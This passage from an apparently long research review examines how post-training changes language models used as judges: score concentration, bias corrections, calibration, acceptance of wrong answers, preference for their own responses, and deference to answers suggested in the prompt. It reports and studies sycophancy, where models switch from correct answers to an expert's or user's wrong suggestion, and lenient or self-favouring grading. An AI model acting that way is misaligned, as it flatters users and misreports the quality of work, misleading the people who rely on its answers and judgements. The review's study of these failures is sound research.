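Sato and colleagues consider the change of scale the most promising of the three, and it gave the best correlation for three of these four judges. But the concentration of scores is a poor guide to which scale will work. Mistral did equally well on the 1–5 scale, with a kurtosis of 1.95, and on the 1–100 scale, with a kurtosis of 12.09. Llama's best correlation after post-training, 0.25, was still below the base model's 0.32 on the 0–9 scale.

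Changing the scale can also change how generous a judge looks. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same responses on thirteen scales and converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 100. On a set of hard chat prompts, the average was 97.4 on the 0–5 scale, 93.3 on the 0–10 scale and 88.3 on a scale from 0.3 to 0.7. On the other scales, 14.2% of individual grades differed from those on the 0–5 scale by more than 10 points, though some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. If an experimenter chose the best scale for each checkpoint separately, a difference in average scores between the base model and the assistant could come entirely from the scales.

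### Correcting for a model's favourite numbers

Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure a judge's favourite numbers before it grades anything. They ask the model for a random number on the grading scale, using ten different wordings, and average the probabilities it gives each number. A model with no favourites would give them all the same probability. When the model grades, the method multiplies the probability of each score y by

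(equal share / probability of y in the random-number test)^λ

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The exponent λ sets the strength of the correction, and the researchers tune it on items with human scores.

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 4, and in the random-number test a model gives 3 a probability of 0.5 and each other number 0.125. An equal share would be 0.2, so with λ = 1 the method multiplies the probability of a 3 by 0.4 and every other probability by 1.6. If the judge gives a response probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.10 for scores 0 to 4, the correction changes the most likely score from 3 to 2 and lowers the expected score from 2.5 to about 2.2. The correction has little effect when the judge gives 3 a very high probability. If 3 has a probability of 0.96 and 2 and 4 have 0.02 each, the probability of a 3 is still about 0.86 after the correction.

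Asato and colleagues tried this with five instruction-tuned judges on four tasks. The table gives the average rank correlation with human scores, which depends only on the order of the scores. In the version shown, the random-number prompt also included the grading instructions. Contextual calibration is an older method that measures a judge's bias toward particular scores by prompting it to grade an empty input such as "N/A".

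| Task | No correction | Favourite-number correction | Contextual calibration | Sato and colleagues' calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of responses | 0.130 | 0.138 | 0.156 | 0.127 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.322 |
| Similarity of sentences | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Relatedness of sentences | 0.563 | 0.617 | 0.628 | 0.558 |

The correction improved the average on all four tasks, but much of the gain on sentence similarity came from one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47. Without that judge, the average gain on sentence similarity falls from about 0.10 to 0.02. The older contextual calibration did better than the correction on two tasks. The calibration that Sato and colleagues had tried lowered the average on all four.

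Including the grading instructions in the random-number prompt helped on three of the four tasks, compared with simply asking for a random number. Vo and colleagues' result would lead us to expect this, because a favourite number that depends on the prompt's wording has to be measured with the wording the judge will see.

The random-number test could also help identify where the bias toward certain numbers comes from. Running it with the grading prompt on a base model and its post-trained version would show whether both produce the same numbers most often when there is nothing to grade. Asato and colleagues tested only post-trained judges.

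### Why less concentration need not mean better grades

Sato and colleagues found a correlation of −0.60 between kurtosis and r across models and datasets, for both translation and grammar correction. They suggest that users without human scores can choose a judge by its kurtosis. But some of that correlation may come from the datasets. Bunching was strong on English–German and English–Chinese, and those translations were also hard for base models to grade. The best base judge reached an r of only 0.33 and 0.34 on them, lower than on any other language pair.

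Gemma's results are the best evidence that bunching lowers correlation. Its correlation fell in the four language pairs where its kurtosis after post-training was 9.70 or higher, and rose in the three where it was 2.73 or lower. Llama's grammar results don't follow this pattern. Its kurtosis rose most on the dataset where its correlation fell least, from 0.14 to 0.12.

Adding noise to a judge's scores can make them less concentrated but also less accurate. On English–German, the post-trained Llama judge has a kurtosis of 21.05 and a correlation of 0.35. Adding normally distributed random noise with the same variance as its scores would reduce the kurtosis, and so the measured bias, by three quarters to about 5.3, but it would also lower the correlation to about 0.25.

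An accurate judge may also bunch its scores. If 90% of a set of translations deserve an 8, a judge that spreads its scores evenly is wrong about most of them. The target should be the distribution of the human scores, not a flat or normal curve. Even a perfect match isn't enough, because a judge could achieve one by assigning the human scores to the translations at random.

### Rankings and labels

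Bunched scores matter less if users need only a ranking. A judge that gives two translations average scores of 7.9 and 8.1 has still ranked them, and its narrow range does little harm if it ranks every pair correctly. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* found that changing the prompt changed the range of scores the GPT-OSS judges used, but the rankings of solutions under different prompts correlated above 0.9.

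Sato and colleagues leave open what post-training does to rankings and to labels such as "good" or "poor", and no published study appears to have measured concentration in either with a base model and its post-trained version. The nearest result on rankings comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), in which Hossain, Yousefi and Lim gave three models further reinforcement learning and had them choose the better response in 1,178 pairs. In one version of the test, each model chose directly, and in the other it scored both responses first. Average accuracy rose only from 61.3% to 62.0%. The models were already instruct versions, so the result shows the effect of a little more post-training, not of turning a base model into an assistant.

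## Accepting or rejecting answers as correct

The most extensive evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who had 37 models judge whether solutions were correct. After post-training, the Qwen models accepted more of their own wrong answers but got better at judging solutions from other model families. This suggests that they hadn't simply become more lenient, since they would then have accepted more wrong answers from other families too.

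### What the 37-model study compared

Sixteen of the 37 models are base models and 21 are post-trained. Lu and colleagues compared the two kinds only within Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two model families from the same developer. They used seven Qwen2.5 base models, five Qwen3 base models, and the post-trained versions of both. They left out Llama 3 because its base models were weak at both solving and judging, and DeepSeek-R1 because they had no matching base models for it.

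"Post-trained" also means something different in each family. The researchers call the treatment "reasoning post-training", but the Qwen2.5 models are ordinary instruct versions. The researchers found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and only 1–2% of Qwen2.5's. Qwen3 also has a post-trained 32-billion-parameter model with no released base, so the family's post-trained average would include a large judge that its base average lacks.

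The team gave every judge the same prompt, with no worked examples. They instructed the model to act as a teacher, assess whether a student's answer was accurate, soundly reasoned and fully addressed the question, and explain its analysis before giving a verdict in a box. This format suits the post-trained models better. The team also discarded outputs with no boxed answer. They report how many solutions they discarded for each model, but not how many verdicts. If the base judges left out the boxed verdict mostly on hard items, their error rates were measured on an easier set of items.

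The nine benchmarks include logic puzzles, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, mathematics, science and general knowledge. A program can check the answers in all of them, so lenient human graders can't have distorted the reference verdicts.

### A judge's own solutions and other models' solutions

Each judge graded its own solutions, those from models of other sizes in its family, and those from other families. Lu and colleagues treat a base family and its post-trained version as separate families, so Qwen3 grading a Qwen3-Base solution counts as judging across families.

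On their own solutions, both post-trained families rejected fewer right answers than their base models did, but accepted more wrong ones. After post-training, Qwen3 judges also accepted more wrong answers from other sizes of Qwen3. Both families improved substantially at judging solutions from other families, and Qwen3 improved more. The study plots these changes without stating the rates, so its text gives their direction but not their size.

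The study's main measure is verifier gain, the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the share of all solutions that are correct. It estimates how much accuracy a program would gain if it kept sampling solutions until the judge accepted one. After post-training, verifier gain was lower when models checked their own solutions and higher when they checked solutions from other model families.

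A smaller gain doesn't have to mean a worse judge. When most solutions are already right, the judge has less to add. In this invented case, post-training improves the judge and the gain still falls:

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Own solutions that are right | 40% | 80% |
| Right solutions accepted | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 30% | 30% |
| Accepted solutions that are right | 61% | 92% |
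| Verifier gain | 21 points | 12 points |

Post-training raised problem-solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3, so better problem-solving probably explains some of the fall in gain.

### Leniency or shared mistakes

Getting better at solving problems can also raise a model's false acceptance rate, though less directly. When each checkpoint grades its own solutions, the post-trained model's wrong answers are probably harder to spot. Suppose a base model makes 40 careless slips and 20 subtle errors, and a judge accepts 10% of the slips and 70% of the subtle errors. The judge accepts 18 of the 60 wrong answers, or 30%. If post-training removes the slips, a judge with the same standards accepts 14 of the remaining 20, or 70%.

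A real judge has shown a change of about this size. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, cites a judge that worked without a reference answer. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 32% to 83% as the model producing the answers got stronger. Qwen3 checks its work as it solves, which would add to the effect because the mistakes left in its final answers are the ones its checking missed.

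A judge can also repeat the mistake it is grading. A model that gets the train question wrong may make the same subtraction error when it grades a wrong answer, and mark it correct. A stricter standard wouldn't help, because the model is comparing the answer with its own wrong result.

Lu and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the solutions from each pair of twelve post-trained models were. The more similar the two models' solutions, the more of the solver's wrong answers the judge accepted. This held for pairs from the same model family and for pairs from different families. The same trend appeared when they measured similarity by the probability the judge assigned to the solver's text. These are correlations, and similar models may share a style as well as mistakes. But the prompt always attributed the solution to a student, so judges can't have accepted their own wrong answers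 because a label named them as the author.

The similarity test included no base models, so it can't show whether post-training creates this bias. The researchers leave open whether the bias comes from pretraining, post-training or both.

The results across families are the best evidence against a general rise in leniency, but the two checkpoints didn't grade the same solutions there either. The Qwen3 judges graded solutions from Qwen3-Base, while the Qwen3-Base judges graded solutions from Qwen3. Qwen3's mistakes are probably harder to spot, which gives the post-trained judges an advantage.

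A fairer comparison would use only the 26 models that belong to neither Qwen3 family. Four of these are DeepSeek-R1 models built on Qwen, so a strict test would exclude them too. The team had every judge grade every solver, so they could run this comparison on their existing verdicts.

Even then, better discrimination could mask a more lenient criterion. For now, the study gives little reason to think that post-training made Qwen's judges more lenient in general. Harder mistakes and shared mistakes could explain why they accepted more of their own wrong answers.

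Getting better at solving problems may not make a model equally good at checking solutions. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models were often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks, across several benchmarks and model families.

### Confidence before and after RLHF

Older work compared base and RLHF models on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a calibrated model gives many answers a 70% probability of being correct, about 70% of them are correct. With an overconfident model, the share might be only 50%.

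In a task close to grading, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave models a question and a proposed answer and measured the probability the models assigned to the answer being true. The models were well calibrated on these judgements, and more capable models were better calibrated. They could also judge their own answers, although this was harder because they tended to find those answers more plausible. Worked examples in the prompt improved calibration more than they improved the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

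RLHF models looked miscalibrated at first, but a simple temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several evaluations. This suggests that much of the miscalibration came from probabilities that were too extreme.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report is the other standard reference. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training worsens calibration, even when accuracy improves. This finding is about a model's confidence in the answer it chose, not its grading of answers from others.

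More recent work suggests that preference training harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the Mistral 7B base model with a version after SFT and a version after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Base models in general were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, even at a billion parameters or fewer.

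The explanation offered there is that base training and SFT use a proper loss, a penalty that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. If a text continues with A 70% of the time, the penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%. DPO instead widens the preferred response's lead over the rejected one, without tying the size of that lead to how often the answer is right.

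The chat format may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so they couldn't separate the effects of format and training. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Experiments that compare graders should therefore present every output in the same role.

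### Why overconfidence is not leniency

A judge can be overconfident without leaning toward acceptance. Suppose half of the answers are correct, and a judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and rejects 90% of the incorrect ones. If it gives every verdict a probability of 99%, it is equally overconfident when it accepts an answer and when it rejects one.

A well-calibrated judge can accept every wrong answer. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones gives each an 80% probability of being right. The judge is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the answers are right. But if it accepts every answer it gives a probability above 50%, it accepts all 20 wrong ones.

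Suppose an RLHF judge gives one answer a 99% probability of being correct and another 1%. A temperature adjustment that halves the log-odds changes these to about 91% and 9%. The judge is now less confident, but with a cut-off of 50% it still accepts the first answer and rejects the second. So if RLHF only made probabilities more extreme, it wouldn't change which answers a judge accepts at that cut-off.

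Post-training that only makes a judge more confident could still change the acceptance rate if the experimenter samples verdicts. Suppose a base judge assigns each of 100 wrong answers a 60% probability of being correct, and its post-trained version assigns each of them 95%. Both judges accept all 100 if the experimenter takes the more likely verdict. If the experimenter instead samples one verdict for each answer, the base judge accepts about 60 and the post-trained judge about 95. The post-trained judge then appears much more lenient only because it is more confident in the verdict that the base judge already favored.

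Overconfidence also makes leniency harder to correct. Raising the cut-off for acceptance from 50% to 80% can make a less confident judge stricter, but it has little effect on a judge that gives nearly every accepted answer 99%. An overconfident model may also have greater firmness, meaning a larger log-odds lead for its answer over a rival, which matters when someone suggests the rival.

### High acceptance rates without a base model

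Post-trained judges accept many wrong answers. In 2024, Thakur and colleagues found a leniency bias above 0.5 in seven of the eight judges in their table, ranging from 0.69 for GPT-4 to 0.99 for Llama-2 70B.

A high leniency bias matters less if the judge rarely makes mistakes, because it applies only when the judge doesn't otherwise give the right verdict. Under this model of leniency bias, Llama-2 70B would pass about 34% of wrong answers and GPT-4 about 9%. Llama-3 70B had a leniency bias of 0.90, slightly above Mistral 7B's, but would pass only about 12% of wrong answers, less than half of Mistral 7B's share.

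Gupta and Joshi reach the same general conclusion about newer judges. On one mathematics benchmark, a language model judge accepted about a third of the wrong answers and rejected about a sixth of the right ones. A rule-based checker on the same benchmark accepted no wrong answers but rejected about a tenth of the right ones, as such checkers often do when an answer is in an unexpected format.

Some judges also accept responses that contain no answer. On average, Llama-3 70B accepted about 80% of responses that were just a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, while OpenAI's o1 accepted 6%.

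Two models trained specifically to grade are exceptions and lean toward rejection. In one test, AceMath-7B-RM, which was trained to score mathematics answers, accepted only 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones. JudgeLM was the only judge in the table from Thakur and colleagues that leaned toward rejection. Two examples are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that training a model to grade can make it more likely to reject answers.

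None of these figures shows that post-training causes leniency, because none comes with the matching base model's verdicts on the same answers. Thakur and colleagues used base models only to answer the questions, not to grade the answers. The base version of Llama-3 70B might accept fewer empty responses than the post-trained version, or nearly all of them.

### Preference for a model's own responses

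Post-training doesn't seem to make models favour their own responses more in pairwise comparisons. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had pairs of models judge which of their two responses was better. Their bias score is the rate at which each judge picked its own response minus the rate at which a panel of three other language models picked that judge's response.

The panel is needed because a model may pick its own responses simply because they are better. For example, the panel picked Qwen2.5 72B Instruct's responses over those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 54.5% of the time, while Qwen picked its own 52.3% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated itself. Without the panel, Qwen would have looked biased, because Llama picked Qwen's responses only 50.0% of the time. On a sample of 100 pairs of responses from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the panel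 agreed with human raters 74% of the time.

In one comparison, the Llama 3.1 8B base model had a bias score of 25.6 percentage points, and the instruct version had 0.2. The base judges' prompts included two worked examples, and the researchers averaged each judge's probabilities over both orders of the responses.

The base model's score may reflect poor judging rather than self-preference. A judge that chooses at random picks its own response half the time. If the panel picks that model's responses only 25% of the time, the random judge gets a bias score of 25 points without favouring its own responses. The same problem could explain why small models scored much higher than large ones. Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct scored 41.7 points against a much stronger 70-billion-parameter rival.

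The result is compatible with the finding that post-trained Qwen models accepted more of their own wrong answers. A pairwise judge must choose between two responses, so it can be lenient toward both without its bias score changing. Each checkpoint also judged its own responses here, rather than the same outputs.

### Sound and unsound methods in Olmo 3

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested a related skill at checkpoints throughout the post-training of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter Think model. They showed each checkpoint a workplace discussion in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, and asked for a single estimate. One source backed its figure with a sound method, with technical jargon that didn't fit the task, or with nothing.

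The score measures how far the model's estimate moved from the average of the other sources toward the source being tested. If the others average 80 and that source gives 50, an estimate of 65 scores 0.5. Discrimination is the score when the source uses a sound method minus the score when it uses an unsuitable one, in cases where no other source agrees with it.

| Checkpoint | Sound versus unsuitable method | Valid versus impossible statistics |
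|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| DPO | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| First RLVR release (3.0) | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Last RLVR release (3.1) | 0.61 | 0.06 |

In Pradhan and Goley's figures, the improvement from 0.44 to 0.61 comes during reinforcement learning, after a dip at DPO, although they describe the rise as steady. This fits the view that some post-training improves the ability to judge. However, Olmo 3's last stage also includes rewards from a language model judge, so rewards for correct answers may not explain all of the improvement.

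The models learned much less about checking statistics. In the last column, only the statistics changed, for example to a margin of error far too small for the sample. Even the final checkpoint gave impossible statistics nearly as much weight as valid ones.

Yet when the researchers showed the final Olmo model the claim alone and asked for a statistical review, it found the impossible margin of error 97% of the time. Under that prompt, it and the five other models tested criticized every claim, including the valid ones. The same models, with the same weights, had given too much credit to bad evidence when they acted as judges.

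These scores measure how much weight a model gives a source, not whether it would accept an answer as correct. The earliest checkpoint tested had already been through SFT, so the results can't show whether the base model could already tell sound methods from unsuitable ones or learned to during SFT.

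## Deference to an answer stated in the prompt

A judge's prompt often contains an answer the judge didn't write, such as a reference answer, a colleague's view or the response under review. Two studies from 2026 found that base models move toward a stated answer and, at around 7 billion parameters and above, usually switch to it more often than their post-trained versions do. A third found that most base models hardly switch at all. Differences in the prompts probably explain much of this conflict. Nearly all of this work tests question answering, so applying it to grading is an inference.

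### The early dispute

In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave Anthropic's models a short biography that revealed a user's opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, then asked for the model's own opinion. Yao and colleagues report that, in this study, large pretrained models already agreed with the user, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this agreement.

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with Google's PaLM base models and their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. Agreement with the user rose with size in both. In the base models, it rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised it at every size, by an average of 26.0% for the smallest model. But OpenAI's base models showed little or no agreement in a rerun of the language-research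 questions cited by Yao and colleagues. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

These questions have no right answers, so they can't show whether a model would abandon a correct answer. The scores also depend on ability. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at finding the option that matches the user's opinion. A base model that can't connect the biography to the options will choose at random, which can be mistaken for independence from the user's opinion.

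Wei and colleagues also ran a test close to grading. They showed models 2,500 wrong sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and asked whether the models agreed. When the prompt included no user opinion, all but the smallest Flan-PaLM model disagreed nearly every time. When the prompt said that a mathematics professor agreed with the sum, all of them tended to agree too. The results cover only Flan-PaLM, so they don't show how the base models would have answered.

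The test also leaves out correct sums, because the models couldn't reliably agree with them even when the prompt contained no opinion. A model that tended to answer "disagree" regardless of the sum would therefore have done well on the version with no opinion.

Brief extra training on claims whose truth had nothing to do with the user's opinion made the larger models almost unaffected by the professor's opinion, but the smallest model began to agree with every wrong sum. Training a judge to be less deferential can therefore make it too lenient, so that it approves everything regardless of the user's opinion.

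### Firmness, push and flip

Counting how often a model switches answers mixes up two things: how strongly it favoured its own answer to begin with, and how far the suggestion moved it. Yao and colleagues separate them using the probabilities a model gives the options before and after someone suggests one:

firmness = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer), with no suggestion in the prompt

push = firmness − the same difference with the suggestion in the prompt

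The logarithms are natural, so a firmness of 1 means the model gives its own answer about 2.7 times the probability of the other, and a firmness of 6 means about 400 times. A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the most probable. With two options, this happens when the push is larger than the firmness. With more options, a push that large is necessary but not always sufficient, because a third option may be the most probable.

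Here is an invented case with two options, in which someone suggests the wrong one:

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Firmness | 1 | 6 |
| Push | 1.5 | 3 |
| Lead after the suggestion | −0.5 | 3 |
| Probability of own answer, before → after | 73% → 38% | 99.8% → 95% |
| Flip | Yes | No |

The suggestion multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by about 20 in the post-trained model and by about 4.5 in the base model, which is about twice the shift in log-odds, yet the post-trained model kept its answer. How often a model changes its answer is enough information for someone who only needs the right answer, but judging how much weight the model gives to other people's claims also requires measuring the shift in odds.

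However, raw pushes aren't always comparable between checkpoints. If post-training only multiplied every log-odds by 4, the base model's firmness would rise from 1 to 4 and its push from 1.5 to 6, but it would flip on the same questions as before. It therefore helps to also compare the push with the model's typical firmness. In the table, the push is 1.5 times the firmness in the base model and half the firmness in the post-trained one.

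### How base models rank their sources

Yao and colleagues applied these measures to their 13 checkpoints, using four sets of multiple-choice questions. They added a sentence before each question that named either the right option or a wrong one. These sentences varied in who was speaking, how reliable the speaker was and how strongly the speaker stated the claim. Each prompt ended with "Answer:", and the researchers read the probabilities of the option letters at that point.

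Post-training multiplied firmness by about 2 to 20, depending on the lineage and the questions. Accuracy usually changed much less. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, OLMo 2 for example got 56% right as a base model and 57% as the final Instruct model.

For a given checkpoint, the shift toward X caused by "I think the answer is X" differed by at most a factor of two or three between the questions where the checkpoint was least and most confident. Its initial confidence varied far more, so confidence largely determined which answers flipped. The more confident post-trained checkpoints flipped less often than their base models, but the suggestion shifted them at least as much.

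Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, similarly found that models switched answers more often when they were less certain, in tests where a user suggested another answer after the model had replied. They tested seven post-trained models and no base models. On economics questions, the models switched on an average of 10.1% of the questions they had answered the same way every time, and on 37.6% of the others.

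Guo and colleagues treat identical answers as absolute certainty, but this is a coarse measure of firmness. With two options, a model with a firmness of 5 gives the same answer 100 times in a row about half the time, and a model with a firmness of 15 does so nearly every time. The "certain" group can therefore include answers that differ greatly in firmness.

The best evidence that deference starts in pretraining is that different sources have nearly the same order of influence on a base model as on its released descendant. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of sentences. For example, a professor's claim generally swayed a model more than the same claim from a stranger described as almost always wrong, and a user who insisted swayed it more than a professor who insisted. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the same sentence had the larger effect on both the base model and its released descendant.

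Those 200 comparisons aren't independent. They reuse the same ten pairs on four datasets, and the Llama 3.1 base model is paired with both Llama's Instruct version and Tülu 3. But the result avoids the problem with raw pushes, because multiplying all of a model's log-odds by the same number doesn't change the order.

Two further checks make it less likely that the findings depend on the chat template or model size. Prompting base models with their Instruct version's template changed no sentence's average push by more than 1.3, though it changed the order of sources considerably for Qwen2.5. The 70-billion-parameter Llama base model was less firm than the 8-billion-parameter Instruct model in both formats, so greater size doesn't produce the firmness that post-training does.

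### The effect of naming an option

Much of the effect of stating an answer in the prompt remains when no one endorses that answer. Yao and colleagues included the sentence "One of the listed options is X", which makes no claim about which option is right. It had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying the answer was X, and between a third and three quarters of the effect of the strongest sentence, in which the user insisted.

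Reading a letter apparently makes a model more likely to produce that letter. The same effect appears with the unreliable stranger's claim. A claim from someone who is almost always wrong is evidence against the answer they name, but none of the checkpoints moved away from that answer on average.

This weakens the claim that base models defer. In base models, the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as a bare mention, while a professor or the user added only about 1 to the log-odds. That multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the speaker's identity does have some effect. But comparing only a prompt containing a professor's claim with a prompt containing no claim would overestimate that effect.

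The effect of post-training on this deference varied by model lineage. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the professor and user attributions ended up 2 to 4 above the bare mention. In the Llama 3.1 lineage, including Tülu 3, they stayed roughly at their base-model levels. If one finished judge gives other people's claims more weight than another does, the reason may be its particular post-training recipe rather than post-training in general.

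### Firmness and sensitivity in 56 models

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) made the same distinction with many more models in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, including 23 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Each question had two options, the right answer and a plausible wrong one. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly at least once in 20 free-form attempts, and only pairs of options where it favoured the right one before any pressure.

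Of the 13 kinds of social pressure tested, eight supported the wrong answer. Their flip rates, averaged over all models, ranged from 17% for a very unsure user to 55% for an expert. The rate was 47% for a very sure user and 46% for a random person. The other five kinds, such as the user claiming to be a professor without giving a view, flipped fewer than 1% of answers.

De Marez and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from endorsing a wrong answer rather than from the social setting. But none of their five controls names an answer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of endorsing an answer from that of merely mentioning it. Adding Yao and colleagues' sentence as a control would have shown how much of the 55% came from the expert's endorsement and how much from the mention alone.

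The difference between two models after a suggestion has two parts:

difference in remaining lead = difference in firmness − difference in push

In the invented case above, the post-trained model's firmness is 5 higher and its push is 1.5 higher, so it finishes 3.5 further ahead. De Marez and colleagues call the part of this difference due to firmness the truth-margin channel and the part due to the push the manipulation-sensitivity channel.

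On the items that both models in a pair could answer, instruction tuning increased firmness by a median of 10.75 and push by a median of 2.67. But the spread of firmness was 3.9 times as wide in the tuned models, which suggests that part of both increases came from a change of scale. When the researchers divided each model's numbers by its own spread, firmness was still clearly higher in the tuned models, by 1.10 standard deviations, but the difference in push was too small to distinguish from zero.

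A pure change of scale would have removed both differences, so the tuned models favoured the right answers more strongly. The evidence doesn't show that they gave suggestions less weight relative to their own confidence.

The flip rate on identical items was 23.3% for the base models and 16.3% for the tuned ones, but the direction of the effect varied with model size. The tuned version did better in 17 of the 23 pairs when each model was judged under the kind of pressure that flipped it most. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. Instruction tuning had a statistically significant advantage above 7 billion parameters but no consistent effect below that size, and when it made a small model worse, it tended to make it much worse.

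The two channels help explain the reversal. Tuning makes small models only modestly firmer, and it also makes models of 2 billion parameters or fewer easier to push relative to their own spread. Larger models gain more firmness, and the push no longer grows in the same way. De Marez and colleagues estimate that removing the differences in both channels would eliminate about 80% of the interaction between size and instruction tuning.

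The comparison between matched models uses more than 28,000 paired observations but only 87 different questions. The lower flip rate holds when the questions are resampled but not when the model pairs are, as one would expect if the effect depends on model size. Most of the open lineages available for comparing judges have 7 to 9 billion parameters, close to the size at which the effect changes direction, so their results shouldn't be extended to much smaller judges.

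### The study in which base models barely moved

Gupta and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that post-training largely creates the susceptibility. They tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, irrelevant facts, wrong worked examples and a fake earlier answer from the assistant. Four of the five base models produced only 0.2–4% as many answer flips as their instruct versions.

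Those percentages compare counts of flips, and the base models had far fewer chances to flip. Gupta and colleagues counted a flip only if a model got the question right without the cue and then gave the suggested answer with it. If the model stayed right, they counted the pair of prompts as resisted. The table uses the total of flipped and resisted pairs as the denominator for a rate, which the study doesn't report for every model.

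| Model family | Flips, base → instruct | Flipped or resisted, base → instruct | Flip rate, all cues | Flip rate, user's suggestion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 → 5,953 | 3,173 → 12,686 | 0.3% → 47% | 0.5% → 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 → 5,222 | 3,987 → 16,458 | 1.6% → 32% | 1.8% → 14% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 95 → 5,626 | 1,437 → 11,290 | 6.6% → 50% | 8.4% → 37% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 → 7,146 | 3,707 → 11,046 | 7.6% → 65% | 7.2% → 43% |
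| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 → 3,677 | 10,248 → 15,583 | 54% → 24% | 25% → 13% |

In the first four families, the instruct model had three to eight times as many pairs on which it could flip or resist as the base model, so comparing flip rates instead of counts narrows the gap. Mistral's base model had 1.7% as many flips as its instruct version, but its flip rate was about 13% as high. A large gap remains in all four families, even for the user's suggestion alone, which is the cue closest to those in the other two studies.

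Firmness can't explain this, because base models are less firm and the same push should flip them more often. The studies largely agree about post-trained models. Yao and colleagues found that these models switched to the option suggested in "I think the answer is X" on 12–52% of the MMLU questions they had answered correctly, and Gupta and colleagues found rates of 13–43% for a user's suggestion. The conflict is almost entirely about base models, so it is worth comparing how each team prompted them.

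### What differed in the prompts

| | Yao and colleagues | De Marez and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | "Answer:" | "Answer:" | Chat prompt asking for a single letter |
| Answers compared in the readout | The options shown, up to four | The two options shown | 16 letters, A to P |
| Base model's prompt | Plain text and chat template | Plain text | Same as the instruct model's |
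| Which flips more | Usually base | Base on average, but not at every size | Instruct, except in Qwen2.5 |

Ending the prompt with "Answer:" strongly prompts a base model to continue with an option letter. A request for a single letter may not, because a base model hasn't learned to follow requests. Gupta and colleagues note that base models rarely gave a usable letter after a misleading argument. After such an argument, OLMo 2's base model had no flipped or resisted pairs on any of the four datasets.

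The low number of usable pairs also suggests a problem with the prompt format. In the test of user suggestions on MMLU questions, Llama's base model had 159 flipped or resisted pairs and its instruct version had 971. Yet Yao and colleagues measured similar MMLU accuracy for the same two models, 64% and 67%, so Gupta and colleagues' prompt seems to have elicited much less of the base model's knowledge than of the instruct model's.

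A model that gives the same letter for every question would look perfectly robust in this test. If it always answered A, it would be right whenever A was correct and stay right when the cue suggested another letter. Two of the 16 letters, A and I, are also common words that can begin a sentence, so a base model could appear to choose them without answering the question.

Gupta and colleagues don't report how often each base model chose each letter, so this is speculation, but one of their results fits it. On the cue based on Hindsight Neglect, a single small dataset, all four of these base models had exactly 81 resisted pairs and no flips. Easy questions could also produce that result, but Gemma's instruct version had no flipped or resisted pairs on the same test.

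Qwen2.5 is the exception in Gupta and colleagues' results because its flip rate fell after post-training, as in the other two studies. It is also the only family whose base model had about as many usable pairs as its instruct version. Gupta and colleagues suggest that using instruct models to prepare its pretraining data may have made the base model more deferential. It may instead have just taught the base model to answer in this format, in which case Qwen2.5 would be the family in which their test worked as intended.

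The chat template alone probably isn't responsible, since Yao and colleagues ran base models inside it and still found the effect. But they kept "Answer:" at the start of the response. Running Gupta and colleagues' cues with "Answer:" at the start of the response, and comparing only the options shown, would directly test this explanation. Until someone does that, the low flip rates of the four base models are weak evidence that base models resist suggestions.

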